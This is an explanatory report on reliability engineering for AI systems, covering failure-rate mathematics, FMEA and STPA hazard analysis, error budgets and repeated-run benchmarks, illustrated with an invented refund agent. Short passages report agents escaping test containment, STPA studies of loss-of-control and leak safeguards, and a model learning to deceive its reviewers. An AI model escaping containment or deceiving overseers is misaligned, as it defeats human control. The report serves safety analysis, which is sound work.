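# Reliability engineering for AI: technical methods, institutions and ethics in practice

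## What reliability means when the system includes people

Reliability engineering deals with how often things fail and how to make them fail less often. Engineers developed it for military radios, aircraft and power stations, and now apply it to artificial intelligence. For an AI system, this means deciding what the system must do, estimating how often it will fall short, monitoring it in use and correcting what goes wrong.

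Reliability here means the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated operating conditions. Those conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings that a reliability claim covers. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, takes a very similar definition from an international standard. Under this definition, a claim that a system is reliable has to specify for how long and for what. A translation service that is reliable for hotel bookings might be unreliable for court documents.

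People are part of almost every AI system. Staff write the model's instructions, approve some of its actions and fix its mistakes. Much of the debate in the field is about whether reliability is a property of the model or of the organisation around it.

### Origins

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter for engineers, traces the mathematics of reliability to nineteenth-century insurers, who needed to know how often ships sank and people died so they could set profitable premiums. The engineering discipline came later, out of military electronics. During the Second World War, according to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, electronic gear on bombers ran for no more than 20 hours without trouble, and 60 to 75% of the vacuum tubes in communications equipment were failing. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* names the unreliable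 vacuum tube as the catalyst for the discipline. Both that history and IEEE's *Reliability Engineering* single out a 1957 report by AGREE, a US military advisory group, as the landmark.

Engineers next applied reliability methods to software, but the methods fit awkwardly because programs fail through design mistakes rather than worn parts. They responded with growth models, which track how the failure rate falls as programmers find and fix faults. In the 2000s, Google and other web companies developed site reliability engineering, in which software engineers run a live service within an agreed allowance of failures. Reliability engineering for AI draws on each of these stages, including some assumptions that do not hold for AI systems.

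### The basic formulas

Engineers write reliability as a function of time, R(t): the probability that a unit survives beyond time t. The failure rate, λ, is the rate at which the units still working fail. If λ stays constant, then

R(t) = e^(−λt)

and the average time to failure is 1/λ, as the US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on the reliability of machinery, sets out. For equipment that technicians repair and put back into service, the usual figure is the mean time between failures, or MTBF.

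If we generously assume that the bomber electronics had an MTBF of 20 hours, then λ is 0.05 failures per hour, and the chance of completing a ten-hour mission without a failure is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The chance of lasting the full 20 hours is only 37%, which surprises people who read an MTBF as a guaranteed life. With the 950-hour MTBF that the handbook gives for later equipment, the chance of completing the ten-hour mission rises to 99%.

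When a system needs every part to work and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. A hundred components at 99% each give a system at about 37%. This largely explains why, as MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability* reports, products made of many high-quality components often did not work in the years before the war.

### Why the formulas fit AI badly

These calculations assume that the system under study stays the same. A pump in its third year is the same pump that left the factory, only a little more worn. NIST's handbook describes the typical failure pattern as a bathtub curve, with many failures early on, a long period at a steady rate, and then a rise as materials wear out. A language model has no materials to wear out, and its stored parameters are the same on the thousandth day as on the first.

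The conditions around an AI model change, and so does the model. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, describe AI systems as ageing through drift, a change over time in inputs or surroundings that puts earlier evidence out of date. Their example is a model that classifies the mood of social media posts and gets worse as slang changes. They also class AI as a "better than new" repairable system, because each release is supposed to improve on the last. But according to NIST's handbook, a repair can leave a system better, worse or the same, and an update to a model can do all of these at once for different users. Whether or not an update improves the model, failures that a team counted on the March version are weak evidence about the June version.

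Failures also cluster. One misworded instruction can produce the same wrong answer four hundred times in an afternoon, but the constant-rate formula treats failures as independent. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) tested this assumption on 479 "disengagements" (exits from self-driving mode, mostly not crashes) that four companies reported from tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They compared the month-to-month scatter with what independent failures would produce, where a ratio near 1 means a good match. The ratio was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. Under the independence assumption, Waymo's cars seemed to be improving slightly. Once Pan and colleagues widened the error margins to fit the real scatter, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. The extra scatter might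 come from failures that set each other off or from differences between months that mileage does not capture, and the data are not enough to tell which.

Clustered failures also make the multiplication rule inaccurate. If one AI system checks another's work and both run on the same model, they will tend to miss the same things, so two 99% reliable systems do not combine into a 99.99% reliable one. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying such figures unless someone has shown that the failures are independent.

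Overall, they think the classical methods still work for AI once engineers reinterpret the terms, with retraining counted as a repair and exposure (the amount of use over which failures are counted) perhaps measured in miles, hours or calls to a tool. That seems right for one fixed version over a short period. Over a year of updates, R(t) describes a series of different systems, so a single number for all of them has no clear meaning.

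### What a reliability claim has to state

This report uses an invented example from here on. A retailer rents a model from another company and uses it to run a refund agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps. The agent handles 20,000 refund requests a month. It pays refunds of up to £200 on its own and passes larger requests to staff.

Suppose the retailer announces that its agent is 99.9% reliable. Pan and colleagues hold that such a claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a set of operating conditions and evidence, and the retailer has given none of these.

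A failure is any outcome or action that the organisation has defined in advance as unacceptable. Paying the wrong amount is a failure, and so is paying the right amount after opening another customer's file, because Pan and colleagues count forbidden actions as failures even when the result is correct. They count a justified hand-over to a human as a success. This is sensible, but an agent that passed every request to staff would never fail, so the retailer also needs a limit on needless hand-overs. No formula can settle these choices, and NIST's handbook leaves them to the engineer and the customer, who may well disagree about whether a refund that arrives nine days late is a failure.

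Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer as a reasoning failure if it follows from invalid reasoning. This standard is harder to apply than one based on payments or file accesses, which leave records that anyone can count. They concede that a model's fluent written reasoning can be made up after the fact, so an auditor who marks it may not be assessing how the model reached its answer.

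The operating conditions for the refund agent would include the languages, the product lines, the payment system, the January rush, and whether the claim covers customers who are trying to cheat. A figure measured during quiet weeks in spring is weak evidence of how reliable the agent will be in January.

Evidence means test results from before launch and records from use afterwards, both tied to the exact configuration the retailer runs. If someone changes the prompt, the model or a tool, Pan and colleagues want the change documented and the affected parts retested. Engineers combine all this in a written argument called a reliability case, and a good one specifies when its evidence is no longer valid.

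The claim also needs a unit. If 99.9% is the share of requests handled without a failure, the agent still fails 20 times a month, and if those failures are independent, the chance of a month with none is about two in a billion. The probability of running for a month without failure is a sensible measure for a pump, but for a service at this volume, the number of failures per thousand requests, sorted by how much harm they do, is more useful.

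### Accuracy, robustness and safety

NIST defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values. For the refund agent, this might be the share of 500 old cases on which it reaches the same decision as an experienced clerk. This score is useful, but it describes one occasion. NIST's handbook draws a similar distinction in manufacturing, likening quality to a snapshot of a new product and reliability to a film of the same product at work day after day. An average score also doesn't show whether the agent decides the same case the same way twice, or whether it broke any rules in reaching its decisions.

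Robustness is the ability to maintain performance across a variety of circumstances, which for NIST include unanticipated uses. A reliability claim, by contrast, covers only the conditions it states. The refund agent could therefore be very reliable under those conditions and still fail when a customer writes in Welsh.

Safety is the property that people most often confuse with reliability. According to the standard that NIST quotes, a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. A system whose parts rarely fail can still be unsafe. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, gives the example of a pressure tank. Raising the tank's burst pressure relative to its working pressure makes it burst less often, but a rupture may then bring new dangers of explosion or chemical reaction. *Safety*,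 a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, retells the example with thicker walls for a tank of flammable gas and adds a remedy, a valve that lets gas out before the pressure gets dangerous. A tank with the valve and thinner, less reliable walls can be safer than a thick-walled tank without it.

Leveson's other case is a real accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had orders to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all controls as they were if any fault occurred in the plant. The computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and was beginning to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The water stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents went into the atmosphere. Every component had met its specification. Leveson concludes that safety arises only in the whole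 system, from the way its parts interact, and that reliability figures should not be used to measure risk.

She is criticising reliability in the older sense, which counts broken components. Pan and colleagues define failure for the whole system, so a release of chemicals would be a failure whether or not any part had broken. This closes only part of the gap, because a list of unacceptable outcomes includes only those somebody thought of, and a low rate of listed failures does not show how bad the rare one will be. The refund agent's £200 limit serves the same purpose as the relief valve. Lowering it to £50 would leave the model just as error-prone but make its worst single mistake a quarter of the size.

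### Whose property is it?

Managers decided on the £200 limit and on the orders at the chemical plant. The argument that reliability belongs to the organisation starts from decisions like these. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure; the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component, taken alone, seems to have failed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes a related point about risk, that the same humanoid robot needs a different safety argument in each place it works. In a care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mainly the maintenance crew, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they begin work.

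Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. Researchers use this term for organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that run hazardous technology with few serious accidents, partly through habits like studying near misses. His example is the South Wales Police face recognition system, which caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants across 15 public events and raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich calls this a false alarm rate of 91.3%, which is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by whom the system misidentified.

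Nine in ten of the tool's alerts are wrong, but there are only about 180 per event, and Dietterich could imagine a police force handling them well if officers checked each one, looked for patterns in the errors and kept the warrant list accurate. He also considered a proposal to put the same technology in American police body cameras. An officer facing someone who may be armed has no time to check an alert, and Dietterich found it hard to think of any organisational design that would help. He advised against deploying AI where the organisation around it cannot achieve high reliability.

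Both halves of the comparison are thought experiments. Dietterich acknowledged that he did not know the details of the South Wales procedures, so he imagined the careful police force in his example. The numbers also do not show that checking works, since a reviewer who sees ten false alarms for every true one may start approving them without a proper check. Still, the same error rate can be tolerable where someone has a few minutes to check and intolerable where no one does, and testing the software alone would not show which situation it would be used in.

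Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, applied this kind of reasoning to language models. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email asking someone to open a link before a deadline, and the harmful part is the linked page, which the model never sees. To refuse all phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They concluded that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners, and that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying a context.

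O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, published in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law. O'Keefe agreed with a number of their points but objected to the blanket form of the claim. Some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and deciding which requires case-by-case judgement.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they said that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They also made an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which they want models to refuse. The main disagreement is about how often the model has the information that a good decision needs, and that has changed since 2024. An agent that can look up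 orders and read a customer's history has far more information than a chatbot drafting a single email, so the model can reasonably make more of the decisions. It can also do more damage. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents got past their containment or reached real systems while ordinary safeguards were weakened or off. Better-run tests would have contained these agents, though a better-behaved model might also have stopped on its own.

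For the refund agent, the division of labour is fairly clear. If the model tends to invent refund rules, the model's developer can reduce the problem for all its customers at once, while the retailer can do much less. But the developer cannot know that the retailer extended its returns period on Monday and forgot to update the agent's instructions. On Tuesday the agent follows those instructions, applies the old period to every request, and refuses refunds to customers who are owed them.

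## Finding the ways the whole system can fail

A test of the refund agent would probably not have caught the forgotten update, because the agent followed its instructions correctly. Somebody at the retailer would have had to anticipate the problem, which engineers call hazard analysis. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers who want to bring hazard analysis to AI have mostly argued for two methods.

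Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the older of the two methods, dates from the 1940s. Analysts break a system into parts or steps and ask how each could go wrong. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed with John Thomas, analysts start with the harms they want to prevent and work back to the people and machines that are supposed to prevent them.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

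A failure mode is one way a part or step can go wrong. Analysts list everything each part has to do, the ways it can fail, and the effect, cause and any means of detection for each failure mode. In the version that Rismani and colleagues used, analysts then score how severe the effect is, how likely the cause is to occur, and how likely the failure is to escape detection, each from 1 to 10. They multiply the scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

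Suppose the retailer gives a duplicate refund 4 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which multiply to 60. Opening the wrong customer's file gets 8, 2 and 9, which multiply to 144. The privacy failure ranks higher, although it is rarer, because it is more serious and harder to notice. But the arithmetic is crude, and a retailer that worked strictly down the list could fix a nuisance before a severe failure. A nuisance with scores of 3, 4 and 4 gets 48, while a failure with the maximum severity of 10 and scores of 2 for the rest gets 40.

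Pan and colleagues' version for AI keeps the list of failure modes, causes, detection signals and controls, but its summary table has no scores. Their main addition is a division into four levels.

The first level covers technical components: the model, its data and the software around it. The refund agent might misstate the returns policy, or the payment service might change its data format. The second level covers the operating loop, in which an agent repeatedly takes in information, decides and acts. Each output can look plausible while the loop goes wrong, for example because the agent relies on an old note in its memory, retries a payment without limit or passes a case to staff too late.

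The third level, the agent's conduct, covers whether it stays within its authority and respects requirements such as honesty and privacy. An agent that retries a payment six times has a faulty loop, and if the duplicates total more than £200, it has also exceeded its authority. Pan and colleagues recommend writing the agent a procedure as detailed as one for a junior employee, then enforcing it through permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive. The fourth level, network and governance, includes errors that spread between agents and weak oversight of the whole system.

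A serious incident can involve every level. In the cybersecurity tests mentioned earlier, Pan and colleagues count the agent's discovery of a way out as a component failure and its decision to continue past the boundary as a loop failure. The effects on real systems were a conduct failure, and the weak supervision of the tests was a governance failure. The levels are therefore more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for classifying incidents. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) instead uses eleven layers, from computing hardware and energy up to coordination between agents.

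Pan and colleagues' example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure can be analyzed at all four levels, although they do not do so themselves. The retrieval software returned an obsolete document, which is a component failure. The assistant presented it without checking its date, which is a loop failure. Somebody had left the old procedure in the library, so change control was weak. The technician's trust looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system produces, which Pan and colleagues list among the human conditions that affect whether anyone catches a technical fault.

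So a case in which no part seemed to fail becomes several small failures once the analysts count document storage and checking as parts. These failures are easier to identify in hindsight, however. An analyst who had written "retrieves the wrong document" months earlier might well have accepted a test in which the assistant found the right procedure for the right machine, and not asked whether the procedure was the current edition.

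### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA has four steps. In the first, the analysts agree on the losses, which are outcomes that the people affected will not accept. For the refund agent, these might be customers going without money they are owed, the retailer paying money it does not owe, and strangers seeing private data. The analysts then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, the agent might decide refunds under rules that are no longer in force, which does no harm until a customer's claim falls between the old deadline and the new one.

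*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), a chapter on applying Leveson's work to AI, explains why hazards are defined this way. The definition covers only states the system should never be in, which designers can often rule out even when they can't influence the surroundings. Each hazard also converts directly into a requirement, in this case that the agent must never decide a refund under expired rules.

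In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Control actions, such as orders and limits, run down the diagram, and feedback runs up. A controller can be a person, a team or software. At the retailer, the policy team controls the agent through instructions, the agent controls the payment service, and support staff decide the large claims. The diagram also includes the company that supplies the model, because it can change the agent's behaviour overnight.

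The diagram depends on how people use the system. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analysed software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. If doctors are free to ignore a warning, it is feedback and they remain in charge, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software is in effect controlling them.

Dobbe sets out four conditions that every controller has to meet. It needs a goal, which includes the safety limits it must enforce. It must be able to act on the process it controls and to observe the state of that process. It also needs a model, meaning a working picture of how the process behaves. (This model may be in somebody's head and is not a language model.) The retailer's policy team has a goal, which is to get refunds right, and can act by editing the agent's instructions. But it sees only the monthly refund total, which doesn't show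 whether refusals were correct. It also wrongly believes that the agent reads the returns page on the website. So the team fails the observation and model conditions, although everyone is doing their job.

Dobbe's own example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities used a system that classified people by risk, and they falsely accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The system relied on illegitimate inputs, did not account for how an accusation would affect a family, and had no safeguards. The only condition it clearly met was the ability to influence decisions. In Dobbe's view, if analysts had included the families in their model of the process, they would have seen the need for proper ways to contest a decision.

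In the third step, the analysts take every control action in the diagram and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For the policy team's action of updating the agent's instructions, these are:

- **The action is missing.** The returns period changes and nobody updates the agent.
- **The action itself does harm.** The update contains the wrong start date.
- **The timing or order is wrong.** The update arrives on Thursday, three days after the new policy.
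- **The action lasts too long or stops too soon.** The Christmas extension stays in the instructions until March.

The last step is to look for causes, in this case the reasons nobody would update the agent. The team may be wrong about where the agent gets its rules, or the task may belong to no one. Each cause suggests a remedy. The retailer could have the agent and the website read the returns period from the same record, and raise an alarm when refusals jump.

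### Both methods on the refund agent

| What happens | Failure mode analysis with four levels | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a refund rule | Component failure. Signal: no matching text in the policy. Control: check the policy before replying. | The agent refuses a refund that a customer is owed. Cause: a wrong picture of the policy. |
| The payment service is slow and the agent pays twice | Loop failure. Control: one payment per order number. | The agent pays when it has already paid. Cause: no confirmation reached it. |
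| The agent opens another customer's file | Conduct failure. Control: access to the current customer's file only. | Found only if the analysts listed loss of privacy at the start. |
| Nobody updates the returns period | Easy to miss, because every part works. | The policy team's update is missing. Causes: poor feedback and a mistaken belief about the agent. |
| Staff approve large refunds unread during the January rush | Easy to miss, unless the analysts treat staff as a part. | Staff approve a refund that nobody is owed. Cause: less time per case as the queue grows. |

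The failure mode analysis is better at finding faults inside the agent. Its entry for the invented rule leads directly to a signal and a control, while STPA can record only that the agent sometimes has the wrong idea, without explaining why. An engineer who knows the payment software will also think of faults, such as a changed date format, that a diagram of teams and orders is too coarse to show. STPA does better on the last two rows because it requires analysts to examine the actions of the policy team and the support staff as closely as those of the agent. Pan and colleagues' table lists new policies among the causes of drift, so an analyst using it might catch the forgotten update, but would have to connect that brief mention to this particular team.

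### Trials on AI systems

The most direct comparison is a 2023 study by Rismani and colleagues, who applied both methods to a text-to-image product. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such systems. Then they ran each method on three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its safety filters, and an artist's use of the product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

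Rismani and colleagues identified 47 failure modes and 47 unsafe control actions, but they describe many of the lists as incomplete, so the equal totals mean little. Both methods led them to notice that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, and so make the product worse for artists from those groups. Only STPA led them to notice that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. However, the same person led both analyses and could have carried ideas from one to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

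In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues used STPA on three systems: the sepsis warning, a learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generation for film storyboards. They had to adapt the method, widening the losses to include creativity and privacy, among others, and adding a class of causes in which the AI changes through retraining or new uses faster than the safeguards around it. Their best example is a doctor who misdiagnoses a baby after misunderstanding a warning. They argue that the software could still pass an accuracy audit, because the danger comes from an imperfect warning combined with a doctor who trusts it too much. They reasoned this from a diagram and did not observe such a misdiagnosis.

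In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) started from a published outline of an argument that an AI company could safely use an untrusted agent for research. Mylius looked for ways the safeguards could fail to stop the company's secrets from leaking. Several of the causes were organisational. For example, staff might detect a leak but delay the shutdown to finish urgent work, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule them. These additions are plausible, but the outline was never meant to be complete, so finding gaps in it was not a hard test of the method. Mylius also acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

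Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt so far in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They reconstructed a typical AI developer from public documents and examined how it uses a coding agent internally, combining STPA with two related methods. The first of these checks a written plan for missing controllers and feedback, and it produced about 50 items. One was that the published plans name someone who can widen the agent's use early but nobody who can narrow it. Using STPA, they found that an order to stop the agent could come too late because the approval procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue.

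The other method deals with ordinary variation in how people work. Carlucci and colleagues used it to identify possible hazards. A human reviewer may read the agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, and so tend to confirm the explanation. Monitoring tuned to one model becomes outdated as soon as the company installs the next. They note that a gap in public documents may not exist inside a real company, and that they have not confirmed any of these hazards in practice.

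All this is laborious, and some researchers have begun handing it to language models. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates four blank entries for each control action, one for each way it can be unsafe. The model has to fill in every entry or explain why it does not apply. They also ran STPA on the tool itself and derived 29 rules for it, covering problems such as citing safety standards that do not exist. A pair of strong models given the tool's design recovered 26 of the rules, while a weaker pair recovered 15.

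That experiment measures agreement with a list that Tetteh and colleagues already had, so it does not show whether the tool can find hazards that experts would miss. The blank entries also guarantee less than they seem to, because the model writes the control structure freely. If it leaves out the policy team, the tool will never create the entry for the forgotten update.

### When every part works

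Leveson objects to counting component failures because accidents can happen when every part works, as at the chemical reactor. Dobbe gives a more recent example, a fatal crash in Florida in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road. US investigators found that the system was not designed to identify a vehicle crossing its path, and that its design allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. Analysts who listed only the functions the designers had intended would not have included a crossing lorry. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI in general, that a system may become hazardous even when each AI in it works exactly as trained.

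The objection seems right about FMEA in its narrow form, and Carlucci and colleagues set the method aside partly for this reason. It applies less to the wider forms. Rismani and colleagues included the artist's choice of images among the steps in their 2023 analysis, and Pan and colleagues include a level for governance. But most of the governance entries in their table concern groups of AI agents, and few concern managers, so an analyst would have to add much of the organisation to the analysis themselves.

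Comparisons outside AI mostly favour using both STPA and FMEA. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* notes that the two methods can lead analysts to different causes and remedies. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, on autonomous ships, cites two studies that concluded STPA covered the most important hazards best, but also one on maritime systems that recommended combining it with FMEA. In McCormack, Read and Hulme's *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, STPA came closest to a benchmark analysis among four methods, which did not include FMEA. A different analyst applied each method, so the result may reflect the analysts' skill rather than the methods.

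The main criticism of STPA is that the results depend on who does it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, whose purpose is to let others check the analysts' judgements. FMEA has the same weakness, since somebody has to decide what counts as a part. *From Silos to Systems* suggests having several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists, which is sensible but multiplies the cost.

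It is unclear how much effort STPA takes. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which applied STPA to a radiotherapy machine, warns that the method is unfamiliar and can take a lot of time. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If that is true, the effort was small for the benefit, though it is easier to say which incidents an analysis would have prevented once they have happened. A retailer with one agent could start by spending an afternoon on the policy team's control actions. Rismani and colleagues advise beginning STPA before FMEA, because it is harder to change how teams and systems interact than to change a single component.

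STPA also doesn't estimate how often anything goes wrong. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because they thought estimates from public documents would look more precise than they were. The radiotherapy team set priorities by how interesting each scenario was to the local department, so another hospital could not reuse those priorities. Without a ranking, a long list of hazards can be hard to act on, and a dangerous one may sit among dozens of trivial ones.

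FMEA's scores are not failure rates either. A 5 for occurrence is somebody's opinion, and according to the radiotherapy review, many studies treat the ranking mainly as a qualitative comparison. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) works through an entry for a model that learns to deceive its human reviewers. It lists the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "Low but non-zero", which is too vague to give a rate. The lack of rates is therefore a fair criticism of STPA but a poor reason to prefer FMEA. With either method, the retailer can learn that its agent might pay twice or apply an old deadline, but to find out how often this happens, it has to count the failures and the requests.

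## Setting a target and testing against it

A count of failures is useful only if the retailer has already decided how many it will accept. Zero is unrealistic for everyday mistakes, which clerks make too. For some failures everyone wants zero, but it is hard to find evidence that the agent comes close.

### From hazards to an error budget

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers set targets for critical systems such as flight controls. The more harm a hazard would cause, the rarer it has to be. For the most serious failures in aircraft, the target can be a probability below one in a billion per hour. How much harm is tolerable is a social and political question that depends partly on who runs the risk and who benefits. The paper reports one judgement that being killed by an autonomous vehicle is a hundred times less tolerable than being killed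 in an accident caused by a human driver. With the refund agent, the retailer saves on wages while customers bear the wrong refusals, so a target that suits the retailer might not suit its customers.

Suppose the retailer sets two targets. It wants the agent to decide 99.5% of requests correctly, perhaps because its complaints staff can fix about 100 mistakes a month. It also wants no more than 1 in 100,000 requests to result in a severe failure, such as opening another customer's file.

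With 20,000 requests a month, the 99.5% target allows 100 wrong decisions. Site reliability engineers call this allowance an error budget, and they agree in advance what to do when it runs out. If the agent makes its hundredth mistake on the 19th, the retailer might stop all changes except repairs and cut the payment limit from £200 to £50, so that staff decide more cases until someone fixes the cause. If the agent has made only 30 mistakes by the end of the month, the team has room to try a new prompt. Agreeing on this beforehand avoids an argument between the manager who wants a new feature and the manager who answers complaints.

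The error budget needs some slack, because an agent with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% will make more than 100 mistakes in nearly half of all months by chance. To exceed the budget in only about one month in a hundred, it has to average about 80 mistakes a month, which is 99.6% correct. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but one misworded instruction could cause 100 mistakes in an afternoon. The monthly total also leaves out a lot, including whether most of the mistakes affect one group of customers.

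### Why rare failures are hard to test for

The target for severe failures is much harder to check. Let p be the chance of a severe failure on one request. If requests are independent, the chance of getting through n requests without a severe failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

Suppose the agent is only just as good as the limit, so p is 1/100,000. For 95% confidence, the retailer needs a run of clean cases so long that such an agent would have only a 5% chance of producing it. That means e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, and

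n ≈ 3/p = 300,000

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 20,000 requests a month, collecting 300,000 cases takes 15 months, and none of them can be a severe failure. If there is one severe failure, the test needs about 474,000 cases, or almost two years of traffic.

The rule also works in reverse. After n cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the agent matched an experienced clerk on all 500 cases in a test, its error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, so a perfect score would not quite support even the 99.5% target.

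Fifteen months is also longer than most versions of an AI system last, and failure counts from one version are weak evidence about the next. If the retailer or its supplier makes an important change every month, each version handles at most 20,000 requests, which at best supports a claimed severe-failure rate of about 1 in 6,700. The test is also hard for a good agent to pass. To have a 90% chance of handling 300,000 requests without a severe failure, an agent would need a true failure rate about 1/28 of the target.

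The retailer could run 300,000 simulated requests in a weekend, but a thousand rewordings of one request are much weaker evidence than a thousand different requests. The 95% figure accounts only for luck in the sample, not for the chance that the cases were unlike real ones or that whoever checked them missed a failure. This is one reason to separate how safe a system is from how confident people can be in that assessment, as Bloomfield and Rushby do. They leave the level of confidence largely to expert judgement.

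Accelerated testing, which Pan and colleagues recommend, can save a lot of work by concentrating on the conditions where failures are most likely or most severe. Suppose the agent opens the wrong file only when a customer impersonates someone else, and 1% of requests are impersonations. Then 3,000 impersonation tests without a failure would put an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for impersonations and 1 in 100,000 for all requests. This saving depends on the assumption that the other 99% of requests don't cause the failure, which impersonation tests cannot check.

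A claim that an AI system causes some harm less than once in a million uses therefore needs either about three million representative cases without that harm or other evidence. By the same arithmetic, an aircraft maker would need three billion failure-free hours to support its one-in-a-billion figure by testing, which is about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aircraft engineers rely instead on understanding how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby say such understanding is seldom feasible for machine-learned behaviour, and that random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) give very low confidence.

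They suggest adding a guard, a simpler program that checks what the complicated one does. If the file store opens only the logged-in customer's file, the retailer can review the small piece of code that enforces this rule instead of waiting 15 months. Guards only work where the check is simple, and no short program can tell whether a jacket was already torn when it arrived.

### Success on repeated runs

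An average success rate does not show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and testers run each task five times. If every task has a 90% chance of success and the runs are independent, the probability that all five runs of a task succeed is 0.9^5, or 59%. If half the tasks have a 100% chance and half have an 80% chance, the average is still 90%, but the probability of five successes rises to (1 + 0.8^5)/2, or 66%. If the agent always fails one task in ten and never fails the others, the probability is 90%. This agent is the easiest to manage, because the retailer can have staff handle the tasks it always fails.

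Because the average does not determine this figure, testers have to measure it. They run a task n times, count c successes, and estimate the chance that k runs would all succeed as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If five of six runs succeed, then pass^4 is 5/15, or one third, although the success rate on a single run is 83%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 18 models. Its questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are easy for most people and come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, all sixteen would succeed only 61%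 of the time, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain questions. The exam includes only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so these figures probably understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports tests much closer to the refund agent's job. Each model attempted 507 business tasks, including refunds and booking changes, 20 times each. A simulated customer revealed some facts only when asked. After each run, software checked the company's records for wrong, missing or extra changes.

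| Model | Success on a single run | Success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind Claude Opus 5 on a single run, but 30 points behind when all 20 runs had to succeed. Claude Opus 5 succeeded every time on nearly half the tasks and had an average success rate of about 36% on the rest. The retailer would want to know which group its refunds fall into. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs made valid changes to the records and ended without an error, so a team that counted only error messages would have missed these failures.

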